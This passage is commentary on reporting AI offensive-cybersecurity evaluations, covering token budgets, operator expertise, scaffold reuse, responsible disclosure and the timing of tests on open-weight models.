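To estimate how soon others could repeat a result, readers need to know what agents can do at several budgets. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time at tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. Reporting only the smaller budget would have greatly understated what a wealthy attacker could do, while reporting only the larger one would have overstated the abilities of a poor attacker. AISI avoids this by plotting agents' progress against the number of tokens used.

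Evaluators should also describe the skill of the people who set up and directed the agent, along with the hours they spent. Ten hours of a leading expert's time may be a much higher barrier than 100 hours of an ordinary programmer's. The most informative test would be to give a specialist and a novice the same agent and budget, because the gap in their results would show how much of the barrier is expertise.

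Readers also need to know which parts of the project others could reuse. A report could separate the cost of the first result from the cost of the next, and state whether the scaffold is public and whether an open-weight model can do the same work. For security tests, it should also state whether anyone was defending the target.

Publishing a dangerous scaffold would make misuse easier, but evaluators can report how long the scaffold took to build without releasing it. They can also warn those at risk before publishing, as Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple.

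The timing of a test affects what anyone can do with the result. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed models but reportedly not open-weight ones so far. AISI tested GLM-5.2 after Z.ai had released it. By then the results could help defenders prepare, but no developer or government could withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.
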